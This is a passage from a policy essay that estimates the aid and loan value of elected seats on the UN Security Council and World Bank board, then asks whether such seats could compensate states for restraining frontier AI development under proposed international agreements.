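The mix of aid also differs for Council members. In a simple comparison of countries on and off the Council, members received 192 percent more budget aid, which goes straight into a government's budget, and 95 percent more project aid. Governments have the most freedom in spending budget aid, which makes it an attractive reward. Members received 137 percent more in loans but only 32 percent more in grants, so much of the extra money has to be repaid. These percentages partly reflect which countries get elected, because they do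 not compare the same country on and off the Council.

The evidence from individual projects is more favourable. A 2013 study by Dreher, Stephan Klasen, Vreeland and Werker found that World Bank projects approved while a country was on the Council were rated as highly, on average, as other projects. They did worse only if the country was in an economic crisis. But the bank was judging its own projects, and a project can meet its targets without doing much for the economy. If a donor pays for a school that the government would have built anyway, the government can spend the money it saves on its supporters, however good the school is.

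### Which regions receive the projects

If leaders use a Council seat to reward their supporters, projects should move towards those supporters during the term. Maria Perrotta Berlin, Raj Desai and Anders Olofsgård tested this by locating World Bank projects within countries. According to *Trading Favors?* (2022), a summary by Misum, a research centre at the Stockholm School of Economics, they examined 2,043 regions in 134 countries, 55 of which served on the Council between 1995 and 2014.

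They looked at the region where a country's leader was born and regions where most people belonged to the leader's ethnic group. A region's needs are unlikely to change just because the country joins the Council, so if these regions get a larger share of projects only during the term, favouritism is a more likely explanation than need.

Berlin, Desai and Olofsgård (2022), in *Trading Favors?*, found that regions of the leader's ethnic group received more projects and larger loans during a term, but the leader's birth region did not. The increase came mainly from IBRD loans and was stronger in countries that always voted with the United States. It was smaller for IDA funding, as we would expect from IDA's allocation formula.

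This fits the idea that powerful states reward loyal members with more freedom as well as more money. However, the same researchers had found almost no sign of it in a 2020 draft of *Trading Favors?*. In that draft, regions of the leader's ethnic group gained during a term only outside Africa, and the gain only partly made up for the fewer projects they received in other years. The gain might have come from leaders favouring those regions or from the bank treating them more equally.

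DiLorenzo (2023), in *International Politics and the Subnational Allocation of World Bank Development Projects*, studied the same question and found little evidence that Council membership affects favouritism within countries. The claim that leaders steer World Bank projects to their own ethnic group during a term remains uncertain, because this study counts against it and an earlier draft mostly contradicted it. None of these studies covers budget aid, which isn't tied to a location and would be easier to divert.

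### The government's gain and the public's gain

A government may value the premium above its face value because the money, like lighter loan conditions, can help it stay in office. Dreher and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Irfan Nooruddin and Vreeland, which found that democracies in IMF programmes raised public wages while they were on the Council, whereas governments without that influence had to cut them. Public employees benefited, but other citizens may have had to pay for the higher wages later through taxes or debt.

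The population may gain in ways that aid figures don't include. *UN Security Council membership* (2023) links a seat to greater security and less conflict. Even a small reduction in the risk of war could be worth more to the public than the extra aid. Uzonyi also cites research showing that states interested in a seat tend to halt violence, so some of the benefit may come before the election, including in countries that go on to lose it.

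The public can also bear costs that the government largely escapes, as Yemeni workers in the Gulf did after their government's vote on Iraq.

A government's choice between a seat and a sum of money therefore does not show which would be better for its citizens. A leader might choose a seat that brings $20 million in budget aid over $50 million in strictly supervised school funding. The public would probably choose the school funding, unless the seat also made the country safer.

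## Turning the estimates into a dollar value

In 2026 dollars, the aid that comes with an elected seat on the Security Council is worth roughly $4 million to $100 million over the two-year term, after subtracting the cost of winning the seat. The range is wide mainly because the size of the aid premium depends on how researchers treat years without aid, and nobody knows in advance whether the Council will have important business. The $60 million in extra World Bank loans is worth much less than its face value because the country has to repay it with interest. These figures exclude the value of influence and prestige.

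### From percentages to dollars

Kuziemko and Werker put the average gain at $16 million a year from the United States and $1 million from UN agencies, rising to $45 million and $8 million in important years. These sums match the study's percentages applied to average aid. US aid averaged $26.45 million per country-year in 1996 dollars, so gains of 59 and 169 percent come to about $16 million and $45 million. UN aid averaged $13.86 million in 1995 dollars, so gains of 8 percent and 55 percent (the estimate from the version with controls) come to about $1 million and $8 million.

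Converted to dollars, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average US gain runs from about zero to $41 million a year.

Kuziemko and Werker describe $16 million as what a typical developing country can expect, but most members probably gained far less. The standard deviation of US aid is $127 million, nearly five times the average. Since aid in these data is never negative, a spread this wide means a few countries received very large sums and pulled the average up.

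The logarithms give a rough idea of what a more typical country received. The average logarithm of US aid is 12.35, counting country-years without aid as 0. In a slightly smaller sample, 16 percent of country-years had no aid. If the share in the full sample was between 16 and 20 percent, the average logarithm for country-years with aid was between 14.7 and 15.4, or about $2 million to $5 million a year. For a country that usually receives $5 million, a 59 percent increase is about $3 million.

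Multiplying average aid by a single percentage also assumes that aid rises by the same percentage for large and small recipients. But the increase in aid during important years went mainly to countries with small populations, so if the biggest recipients tend to be populous, $45 million is too high even as an average.

The 40 percent estimate, which leaves out years without aid, gives a US premium of $11 million in important years instead of $45 million. The matching estimate for UN aid gives $2 million instead of $8 million. Strictly, the 40 percent should be applied to average US aid in years with some aid, which was about $31 million. That would make the US premium $13 million.

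The estimates for individual UN agencies also suggest that $2 million is more accurate. UNICEF's 63 percent premium is worth $1.2 million, because its aid averaged $2 million per country-year. Adding the important-year estimates for the other four agencies brings the total to $2.1 million, though none of those four estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. All remaining UN agencies together averaged about $2 million per country-year, so they are unlikely to account for the missing $6 million.

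### In today's dollars

A 1995 dollar is worth $2.21 today, and a 1996 dollar $2.15. The US consumer price index averaged 152.4 in 1995 and 156.9 in 1996, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-*, and reached 337.5 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The conversion is less exact for UN aid, because Kuziemko and Werker adjusted those figures for prices in each recipient country rather than in the United States.

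The table shows the yearly premium in millions of dollars.

| | US aid | UN aid | Total, mid-1990s dollars | Total, October 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all years | 16 | 1 | 17 | 37 |
| Important year, main version | 45 | 8 | 53 | 115 |
| Important year, years without aid dropped | 11 | 2 | 13 | 27 |

At the average rate, a two-year term brings $34 million, or $73 million in today's dollars. If both years are important, the main version gives $106 million, or $229 million today, and the smaller estimates give about $54 million today.

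Some of this money may be worth less to the country than its face value, because the US figures include loans and count commitments rather than payments.

### How much of a $60 million loan is a gift

Kaja and Werker's $60 million is harder to convert because the abstract of their study does not give the year of the dollars or make clear whether the sum covers one year or a whole term. Studies of this kind usually compare yearly lending, so a yearly figure is more likely. The sum is worth about $118 million today if it is in 2000 dollars, or about $93 million if it is in 2010 dollars.

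The value of such a loan to the country depends on its grant element:

Grant element = 1 − (present value of repayments ÷ sum lent)

The present value of a payment due in year *t* is the payment divided by (1 + d)^t, where *d* is the interest rate the country would pay elsewhere. Suppose a country borrows $100 for one year at 5.2 percent when commercial lenders would charge it 7 percent. It repays $105.20 after a year, which is worth $98.32 today, so $1.68 of the $100 is a gift. A longer loan contains a larger gift because the country saves interest every year.

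For a loan that the borrower receives all at once and pays interest on every year, the formula becomes:

Grant element = (1 − r/d) × (1 − A) − f

Here *r* is the lender's interest rate and *f* is its up-front fee as a share of the loan. *A* is the present value of one dollar of principal repaid on the loan's schedule. If the lender charges the market rate, *r* equals *d* and the loan contains no gift, however long it lasts.

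The IBRD's rate is a market benchmark (for dollar loans, the overnight rate SOFR) plus a spread. World Bank guidance for borrowers divides the spread into a contractual margin, the bank's own funding cost and a premium for loans of more than eight years. SOFR was 3.66 percent at the start of July 2026, according to IFAD (2026), the UN's agricultural development fund. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in September (Business Standard, *US inflation rises 0.4% in Oct*, 2026). Adding this increase and an assumed spread of 1.3 points to the July rate, an IBRD loan now costs about 5.2 percent. ONE Data gives the same figure for 2024, up from 1.4 percent in 2020.

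The World Bank's *IDA Financial Products* lists an up-front fee of 0.25 percent for IDA's non-concessional credits, which are priced like IBRD loans. We assume the same fee here, and that the country pays only interest for five years and then repays the principal in 20 equal yearly instalments. The country would then keep each dollar for an average of 15.5 years, within the 20-year limit that the World Bank's *Lending Rates & Fees* gives for similar IDA loans.

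If the country would pay 7 percent elsewhere, *A* is 0.378 and the grant element is (1 − 5.2/7) × (1 − 0.378) − 0.0025, or about 16 percent. The gift in a $60 million loan is then $9.5 million. The result depends heavily on the market rate:

| Rate the country would pay elsewhere | Grant element | Gift in a $60 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | −2% | −$1.4 million |
| 6 percent | 7% | $4.4 million |
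| 7 percent | 16% | $9.5 million |
| 8 percent | 23% | $13.8 million |
| 10 percent | 35% | $21.0 million |

A rate of 7 percent is realistic for a middle-income country with fairly good credit, and 10 percent for one that investors distrust. The last row probably overstates the gift, because part of a high market rate compensates lenders for the risk of default. A government that might default on its bonds, but would always repay the World Bank, gives up the option to default when it borrows from the bank. But a government that cannot borrow commercially at all may value the loan for reasons the formula leaves out.

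The gift can also change during the life of the loan, because the rate on most IBRD loans resets twice a year. Investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December. That would make IBRD loans more expensive, and the gift would shrink most for countries whose market rate did not also rise.

On these figures, a two-year term on the World Bank's board brings a country a gift worth roughly $15 million or $82 million in today's dollars, depending on the assumptions. The lower estimate applies if the $60 million covers the whole term and is in 2010 dollars, and the country could borrow elsewhere at 7 percent. The higher one applies if the $60 million is a yearly sum in 2000 dollars and the market rate is 10 percent.

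Both figures assume that the country would not otherwise have received the loans. If a director only gets a $60 million loan approved a year early, receiving the same $9.5 million gift a year sooner is worth about $0.6 million to the country.

IDA loans contain a much larger gift per dollar than IBRD loans. On a 50-year IDA credit, the country repays 2.5 percent of the principal a year from year 11 to year 50. If the credit carried no interest and the market rate were 7 percent, 83 percent of the amount lent would be a gift. But the extra lending to board members comes from the IBRD.

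### The net value of a Council seat

A government deciding whether to campaign for a Council seat doesn't know whether its term will include an important year. The expected value of the money, after costs, is:

V = Σ g × [(1 − p) × N + p × I] ÷ (1 + d)^t − C

The sum runs over the years of the term, *t*. *I* is the premium in an important year, *N* the premium in any other year, and *p* the chance that a year is important. Each source of money has its own grant element, *g*, which is 1 for a grant. *C* is the cost of winning the seat, which the country pays before the term begins. Because the premiums below are in constant dollars, *d* is an interest rate after inflation.

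The $16 million average cannot serve as *N*, because it includes important years. Applied to average US aid, Kuziemko and Werker's estimates imply that aid falls by $2 million in quiet years and rises by $14 million in middle years. The midpoint is $6 million, or $13 million in today's dollars. Their estimated effects on UN aid in those years are close to zero.

The estimate of *p* depends on the period used. From 1946 to 2001, 23 of 56 years were important (41 percent), but from 1970 to 2001 only 7 of 32 were (22 percent).

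The low case uses the smaller premiums and the later period, and the high case uses the main version and the whole period. The grant elements, discount rates and costs are assumptions. Dollar figures are in today's money.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an important year | 22% | 41% |
| US premium in an important year | $23 million | $97 million |
| UN premium in an important year | $4 million | $18 million |
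| Premium in any other year | $0 | $13 million |
| Grant element of US aid | 80% | 100% |
| Grant element of UN aid | 100% | 100% |
| Discount rate | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of winning the seat | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Net value** | **$3.6 million** | **$101 million** |

In the low case, an important year is worth 0.8 × $23 million + $4 million, or $22.4 million. Each year has a 22 percent chance of being important, so the expected gain is $4.9 million a year. Two years of that gain, discounted at 10 percent, are worth $8.6 million. Subtracting the $5 million cost leaves $3.6 million.

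In the high case, an important year is worth $115 million and any other year $13 million. The expected gain is 0.41 × $115 million + 0.59 × $13 million, or $54.8 million a year. Discounted at 5 percent, two years of that gain are worth $102 million, and subtracting the $1 million cost leaves $101 million.

Most of the difference between the low and high cases comes from the premiums. Using the low case's premiums in the high case, with nothing else changed, reduces its value from $101 million to about $20 million. So the treatment of years without aid matters more here than the discount rate or the cost of the campaign.

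Even the low case overstates the seat's value for many countries because it starts from average US aid. A country that usually receives $5 million a year in 1996 dollars would lose about $2 million by the same calculation. It would gain financially only if it could win the seat for less than about $3 million, which might be possible when its turn comes in a rotation.

A member's actual gain can be far from the expected value. With the high case's premiums, a member that serves in two important years gains $213 million after costs, while one that serves in two quiet years may gain nothing and lose what it spent on the campaign.

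Both cases leave out the election year, when US aid was 52 percent above its usual level. That increase is worth about $30 million at the average, though the seat may not have caused it. Both cases also leave out IMF and World Bank loans. If a member received an extra $100 million from the IBRD and could borrow elsewhere at 7 percent, that loan would add about $16 million.

*V* would be the lowest price a government should accept for its seat only if it cared about nothing but this money. A government that wanted a say on a war next door might refuse $100 million even in the low case. Another might accept less than *V* because its seat forces it to take sides between powerful states.

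### Whether the old figures still hold

The main estimates use data that end in 2001 or 2015. In 2025 the United States closed USAID, the agency that ran most of its civilian aid, and several European governments have also cut their aid budgets. How much these cuts reduce the premium depends on whether a seat raises a country's usual aid by a percentage or by a roughly fixed amount.

Suppose usual US aid to a country falls from $50 million a year to $20 million. If the premium is 40 percent of usual aid, it falls from $20 million to $8 million. But if the United States still needs the country's vote and the country's government still wants $20 million for it, the premium stays at $20 million, which is now 100 percent of usual aid. Kuziemko and Werker estimate the premium as a percentage, so they assume the first pattern rather than test it. If donors are buying votes, a fixed payment is at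 least as plausible, because a vote is worth no less to them when their other aid shrinks.

The United States can still pay without USAID. Kuziemko and Werker noted that the administration can allocate some funds at its own discretion, and that Congress can set a minimum for a particular country and require payment within 30 days of the law's passage. Military aid never depended on USAID. But the cuts do weaken the threat of punishment, because the United States cannot take aid away from a country, as it did from Yemen, if that country has already lost it.

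Congress may now matter more than the closure of the agency. Democrats won back both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, as Business Standard reported. In the past, when the opposition controlled part of Congress, loyal members received their rewards as World Bank loans rather than US aid. If that pattern returns in January 2027, loans will replace much of the aid.

This would make the premium look larger than it is. At a grant element of 16 percent, a country needs about $6.30 in IBRD loans to gain as much as it would from $1 in grants. Matching the average US premium of $34 million in today's dollars would take nearly $220 million in loans a year. That is less than half a percent of what the IBRD committed in its latest fiscal year, so the bank could afford to lend that much to each of a few members if the Trump administration were willing to ask.

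Berlin and colleagues suggest that some leaders direct IBRD loans to their supporters. A leader who can do this, and leave a successor to repay most of the loan, may value it at far more than 16 percent of its size.

Other governments could pay too, including Germany, Japan and the Gulf states, though budget cuts may now limit what Germany can offer.

China can lend on a large scale, but its loans have become less generous. Its average rate for African countries rose from 2.5 percent in 2020 to 5.7 percent in 2024, according to ONE Data. On the repayment schedule used above, and with a market rate of 7 percent, the gift in a Chinese loan falls from 40 percent of the loan's face value to 12 percent. If China nevertheless began to compete with the United States for the same votes, members could ask both for better offers, and the premium could rise even while total aid fell.

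## Using a seat as payment for AI restraint

The aid that follows a seat would cover only a small part of what a state loses by giving up a serious AI programme. In the worked example below, such a state loses about $620 million over 20 years, while the high estimate for a term on the Security Council is $101 million. A poor state without an AI industry might accept a seat with little or no extra cash, but it has little frontier AI to give up. Both comparisons use a seat value from another institution, because no existing AI body has seats like those in the aid studies.

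### What researchers and governments have proposed

Most proposals offer states technology rather than seats. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) considers how countries that lead in AI could share computing power, access to finished systems or profits with other countries. The leading countries could reserve these benefits for states that join safety agreements. If the promise is credible, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a race it will probably lose.

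*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes similar incentives, including joint laboratories, and a harsher one that would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. In a related suggestion, President Macron argued in November 2026 that access to markets should depend on accepting a set of AI security principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

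Proposals for joint projects come closest to paying states with influence. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based project to develop advanced AI safely. States that would otherwise be sidelined could influence its direction and share its benefits. If those states also gave up their own frontier projects, they would be accepting restraint in exchange for influence. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire AI systems and distribute them to countries that the market serves badly.

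*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Parties would have to keep every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. States outside the treaty would get no AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised.

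An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first it would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other states that joined would get access to chips but no vote on the Council, though it could invite them to its debates and show them sensitive information.

Governments have proposed much less. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. It mentions no seats, money or chips. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report that draws on Politico, says that Finland's president would like the institution to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that the call does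 not ask anyone to stop or slow research. The signatories include Canada and the United Arab Emirates, where companies are pursuing frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

### The bodies that exist so far

*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence. According to the UN, its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government. A government cannot instruct a member who is its citizen, so nobody could offer that government a place on the panel as payment.

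A place at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance has no value as payment for restraint, because the Dialogue is open to every government, including those that refuse restraint. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one, in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They met to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Shortly beforehand, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) warned in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that the Dialogue could become merely symbolic without workstreams and regular reporting.

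The Security Council has also taken up AI. It heard from the heads of AI companies in September 2026, but many members said it should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. If the Council voted on sanctions over a dangerous AI project, its elected members could expect the kind of attention they have received over wars.

Money and chips have so far only been proposed. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a November 2026 summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, suggested regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building. He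 wants member states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

| Body | Do states hold the seats? | Does it decide anything contested? | Does it hand out money, chips or model access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No, experts serve as individuals | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Every government may attend | No | No |
| Institution in the leaders' call | Not specified | Perhaps, through standards and verification | Not specified |
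| Executive Council in the draft treaty | Yes, at first only the US and China | Yes, including training limits and inspections | It controls access to chips but gives out no money |
| MAGIC joint project | States would join by treaty | Yes, the direction of AI development | It would share benefits among members |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Not settled | It would have to choose whom to serve | Yes, access to AI systems |
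| Proposed UN fund and regional chip pools | Not settled | They would have to choose recipients | Yes, money or computing power |

A seat is unlikely to attract money unless seats are scarce and governments disagree about what the body should do. Neither UN body meets those conditions. The draft treaty's Executive Council does, but a seat there could also cost money, because the Council's members would fund the coalition's entire regular budget.

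### The cash a state would need

If a state receives a seat in return for restraint, the lowest sum it should accept on top is:

Cash needed = cost of restraint − net money value of the seat − value placed on influence itself

The cost of restraint is what the state gives up by signing, compared with what it would have if it refused. The net money value of the seat is the extra aid plus the gift element of extra loans, minus the cost of winning the seat. The value of influence is what the government would pay for a say in the body's decisions if the seat brought no money. All three must be present values over the same period. If the net money value and the value of influence together equal or exceed the cost of restraint, the state should accept the seat alone. The aid studies inform only the net money value.

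A government that gives up an AI programme loses the programme's expected benefits but keeps the money it would have spent. If it was spending $100 million a year on training models and expected benefits worth $150 million, restraint costs it $50 million a year, not the full $100 million.

The cost also depends on how much computing the agreement bans. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. A run at the banned level of 10²⁴ operations would therefore need 1,600 of these chips for a week. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, that comes to about $0.7 million, or $1.3 million if the chips run at half their full speed. Dennis and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train two 2023 models cost far more, at $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The draft treaty would stop training runs that a small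 national programme can easily afford. An agreement that banned only models at today's frontier would cost the same programme little, because it could not have built one anyway.

### Two worked examples

The two states in these examples and their budgets are invented. Suppose each state signs a 20-year agreement with the draft treaty's limits and receives one two-year term in an AI body whose seats are worth as much as an elected Security Council seat. Future costs are discounted at 5 percent a year, so a cost of $1 million a year for 20 years has a present value of $12.5 million.

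The first state is poor and has no AI industry. It gives up no existing project, but it spends $1 million a year on a small office that keeps a register of chips and receives inspectors. The agreement would not necessarily deter investors. For example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have announced a $1 billion digital initiative in Kenya that includes support for local firms building AI services. Limits on large training runs would barely affect such firms.

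The second state spends $200 million a year on a national AI programme. Half goes on training runs that the agreement would ban, and the rest on applications and smaller models that it would allow. The government expects $1.50 in benefits for every dollar spent on training, so giving up the banned runs would cost it a net $50 million a year.

| | No AI industry | National AI programme |
|---|---|---|
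| Yearly cost of restraint | $1 million | $50 million |
| Cost over 20 years | $12.5 million | $623 million |
| Net money value of the seat | $3.6 million to $101 million | $3.6 million to $101 million |
| Cash needed if influence is worth nothing | $9 million to none | $522 million to $620 million |

The first state would accept the seat without any cash in the high case, but in the low case it would also need about $9 million in cash, unless it valued the influence at that much. A country that usually receives little US aid could lose about $2 million on the seat in the low case, and would then need $14.5 million.

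A state without an AI industry may still be giving up the option of having one. If the first state thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it would otherwise soon start a programme like the second state's, its expected loss grows by $31 million, and the cash it needs in the low case rises from $9 million to $40 million.

For the second state, the seat covers at most a sixth of the loss. The state's expectations about the programme matter more than the seat. If each dollar spent on training brought $1.20 in benefits instead of $1.50, restraint would cost $249 million rather than $623 million. That difference is almost four times the seat's value in the high case. For comparison, the United States pledged $100 million in 2024 to help developing countries as a group gain access to AI and build the capacity to use it.

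A threat could reduce the cash needed far more than a seat could. Suppose that refusing to sign would cut the second state off from AI chips, so that its training programme would bring a net benefit of only $10 million a year. Signing would then cost it $125 million rather than $623 million, and in the high case it would need only $24 million in cash. The state would be no better off, because it would need less cash only because refusing had become worse. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could similarly use shared benefits to push weaker states into policies against their interests.

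### What a say over the limits might be worth

The aid studies do not measure the value of influence, but some of it can be worked out from what a state gives up by restraining its AI development. Under the draft treaty, a technical body can propose new training limits. It has a reason to tighten them because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of three every year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. A state that signs therefore doesn't know how much it will eventually have to give up.

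Suppose the second state sees a 20 percent chance that the body will soon tighten the limits and double its $623 million loss. A veto over that decision would be worth up to 20 percent of the added loss, or $125 million. An ordinary vote that reduced the chance from 20 to 18 percent would be worth about $12 million. The same vote would be worth almost nothing to the first state, which has no training programme to protect, though its government might care about other decisions or the prestige of a seat.

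So the cash needed could differ greatly between two seats that bring the same aid. Every member of the draft treaty's Executive Council would have a veto, which elected members of the Security Council lack.

### Money and influence together

The formula subtracts both the money and the value of influence, but a state that sells its vote gives up the influence. Suppose a state with a seat can either receive $100 million by always voting as a donor wishes, or vote freely and have influence it values at $60 million. The seat is worth $100 million to it, not $160 million, so a negotiator who subtracted both sums in full would offer $60 million too little.

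A member might avoid the choice by selling only the votes it doesn't care about. If it casts 20 equally priced votes and cares about only four, it could sell the other 16 for $80 million and keep the full $60 million of influence, for a total of $140 million. But donors may not pay vote by vote, since the extra US aid went to members that voted with the United States every time.

Directors on a lender's board seem to win loans for their countries through their own efforts, so the money a seat brings need not come from selling votes. A director can win these loans and still vote freely on general policy. To avoid counting the same influence twice, a valuation that already includes the extra loans as money should count only the state's say over other matters as influence.

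### How many states get a seat

An agreement on frontier AI would need far more participants than the Security Council's ten elected members, so if every participant received a seat, each seat would probably bring in less money. In the high case, the ten members together would receive about $1 billion over a term. If donors spent the same total on 180 members, each would get about $5.6 million. Payments could fall further if a donor needed only half the votes, because members would compete to be among those it paid.

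The total might also rise, since a donor would have more votes to buy. Candidates for the Security Council already offer favours for votes in the General Assembly, so even plentiful votes can have a price, though probably a low one.

The best option is to keep the seats scarce and let states take turns. If 180 states shared 20 seats for two-year terms, each would sit once every 18 years. In the high case, each state in the first group would gain $101 million, while each in the last group would wait 16 years for a seat worth $46 million today. The average would be about $71 million, so rotation preserves most of the value if states trust the body to last until their turn. States near the end of the queue would need more cash than those near the front, even though all would begin their restraint on the same day.

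The draft treaty goes further and leaves almost every state off the council. Scher and colleagues want few council members because the agreement is easier to change when fewer states have to consent. They expect that states with great power or particular leverage over AI development might join later, and that negotiations will decide which ones. Any new member could block the budget or an inspection until the others met its demands. That veto could make the seat worth far more than one without it, but it would also make the United States and China reluctant to offer the seat.

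### States that receive no aid

The main US aid estimates leave out China and rich countries. A rich state with an AI programme should therefore count the seat's money value as zero, or as negative if it has to campaign for the seat. If the second state in the example were rich, it would need the full $623 million unless it valued influence for its own sake.

These may be the states whose restraint matters most. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as other countries where companies are trying to reach the frontier. None of these three would give up a serious programme in the hope of more development aid.

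But rich states do campaign for Security Council seats, for influence or prestige. They could want an AI seat for the same reasons, and they could care much more about limits that affect their own industries. The campaigns do not show whether such a seat would be worth anywhere near $623 million.

Poor states may also matter more than their own AI programmes suggest, since a developer could avoid the limits by building a data centre in any country outside the agreement that could obtain the chips. A promise from a poor country to register and monitor its chips would close off that option. The price of that promise might be low, because the country would be giving up income from a possible foreign project rather than an industry of its own.

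For the state in the lead, the question is whether an equal agreement is attractive at all. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two rivals deciding whether to join a treaty. The leader may refuse if it is likely to win the race, values winning highly and sees little danger of catastrophe. A simplified version of the condition is that the leader stays out if:

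chance of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of winning > value of the agreement

Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and catastrophe are each worth 0. With an 80 percent chance of winning and a separate 20 percent chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5, or 0.96, so the leader signs. If the chance of catastrophe is only 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader refuses.

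The rival, which is behind, could then offer the leader concessions that raise the agreement's value to the leader above 1.08. One possible concession is control of the treaty's institutions, and the draft treaty gives the United States and China that control. Seats may therefore work best for compensating the states with the most to give up. The aid studies provide no evidence about those states.

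### Two years of aid for decades of restraint

The premium in US aid mostly disappears when a member leaves the Security Council, but Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. One remedy is to let a state keep its seat for as long as it keeps its promise. At the high case's rate, 20 years of continuous membership would bring the second state $683 million, slightly more than it loses by keeping the promise, before subtracting the cost of winning the seat. At the low case's rate, it would bring only $61 million.

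The high figure is optimistic because it assumes that donors would keep paying the same price each year to a member they knew would hold its seat for 20 years. They might instead come to an understanding with a friendly government and stop paying for individual votes. A permanent seat for one state also means fewer turns for others.

A state may also be unable to restart its programme if the payments stop, because its engineers will have left and its chips will be out of date. The leading states know this, so they have less reason to keep paying once the programme has gone. Dennis and colleagues warn that if leading states withdraw promised benefits, countries that had relied on them could end up more vulnerable than before.

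Access to AI models is especially easy to withdraw. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*). The order responded to a reported way around the models' safeguards and had nothing to do with any treaty. But a country that had given up its own models in return for access would have had no substitute.

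Yearly payments would solve part of the problem, because either side could stop as soon as the other broke its promise. But if the leading states stopped paying and the second state needed three years to rebuild its programme, it would still lose about $150 million. The leading states could deposit that sum with a third party when the agreement began, and the third party would release it to the second state if the payments stopped. A seat cannot provide this protection, because no one can deposit future votes or the aid they might attract.

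### Who pays for the seat later

Offering a seat doesn't save a state money if that state also provides the aid that the seat attracts. If the United States gives a country a seat worth $100 million in extra aid and then provides the aid itself, it spends as much as if it had paid the country in cash, and it also adds a member whose vote it then has to win.

A seat is a better bargain than cash if someone else provides some of the money. IMF and World Bank loans draw mostly on other countries' funds, and several governments might compete for the same member's support. The United States would also pay extra mainly when it needed the member's vote on something important, whereas cash is spent even if the body never faces a difficult decision.

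But a rival such as China could win the vote and use the seat to help block measures that the agreement needs. Members might also sell their votes on whether another state had broken the rules, which could undermine the restraint that the seat was meant to secure.

One way around this is a seat without a vote. Under the draft treaty, invited states could join the Executive Council's debates and see some of its sensitive information, which would give them a voice and early warning of new limits but no vote to sell. The offering states would give up little, though they would risk leaks. Such a seat would probably bring little extra aid, so the invited government would have to want the influence itself, and the aid studies could not help set the seat's price.

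### A body that controls computing power

These comparisons all assume that a seat in an AI body would bring in roughly as much money as a seat on the Security Council. If the body could decide who received scarce chips or computing time, its seats might be worth far more. The nearest precedent would then be the World Bank's board, where a seat brings extra IBRD loans.

Suppose a body gives out $5 billion of free computing time a year among 100 states. Equal shares would be $50 million each. If instead 20 of the states hold seats and get $100 million each, the other 80 share the remaining $3 billion and get $37.5 million each. The seat premium is then $62.5 million a year, and a two-year term is worth $116 million, more than the high case for the Security Council. A state that kept its seat for 20 years would gain $779 million, enough to cover the second state's loss without any cash.

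For this to happen, members must be able to choose who gets the computing time. If a formula set each state's share, a seat would probably add nothing, as at IDA in recent decades. Recipients must also be able to use the computing time. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, and only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Computing time that costs $62.5 million to provide could be worth much less to a country with few engineers and unreliable electricity.

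The premium would also leave each of the 80 states without a seat with $12.5 million a year less than under equal shares, so each would have less reason to continue its own restraint. A body that needed broad participation might do better to attach benefits to membership rather than to seats. The draft treaty does roughly this, because joining it gives a state access to chips whether or not it ever sits on the Executive Council.

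Sharing computing power could make restraint harder. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that a state that is far behind may enter the race once shared technology narrows the gap. Inspectors could reduce this danger by checking that the state used the shared chips only for permitted work. The body could also keep the chips in its own data centres and give states access over the internet, as some proposals for shared computing pools suggest. But remote access can be cut off at any time, so this safer arrangement requires a state to place more trust in the supply continuing.
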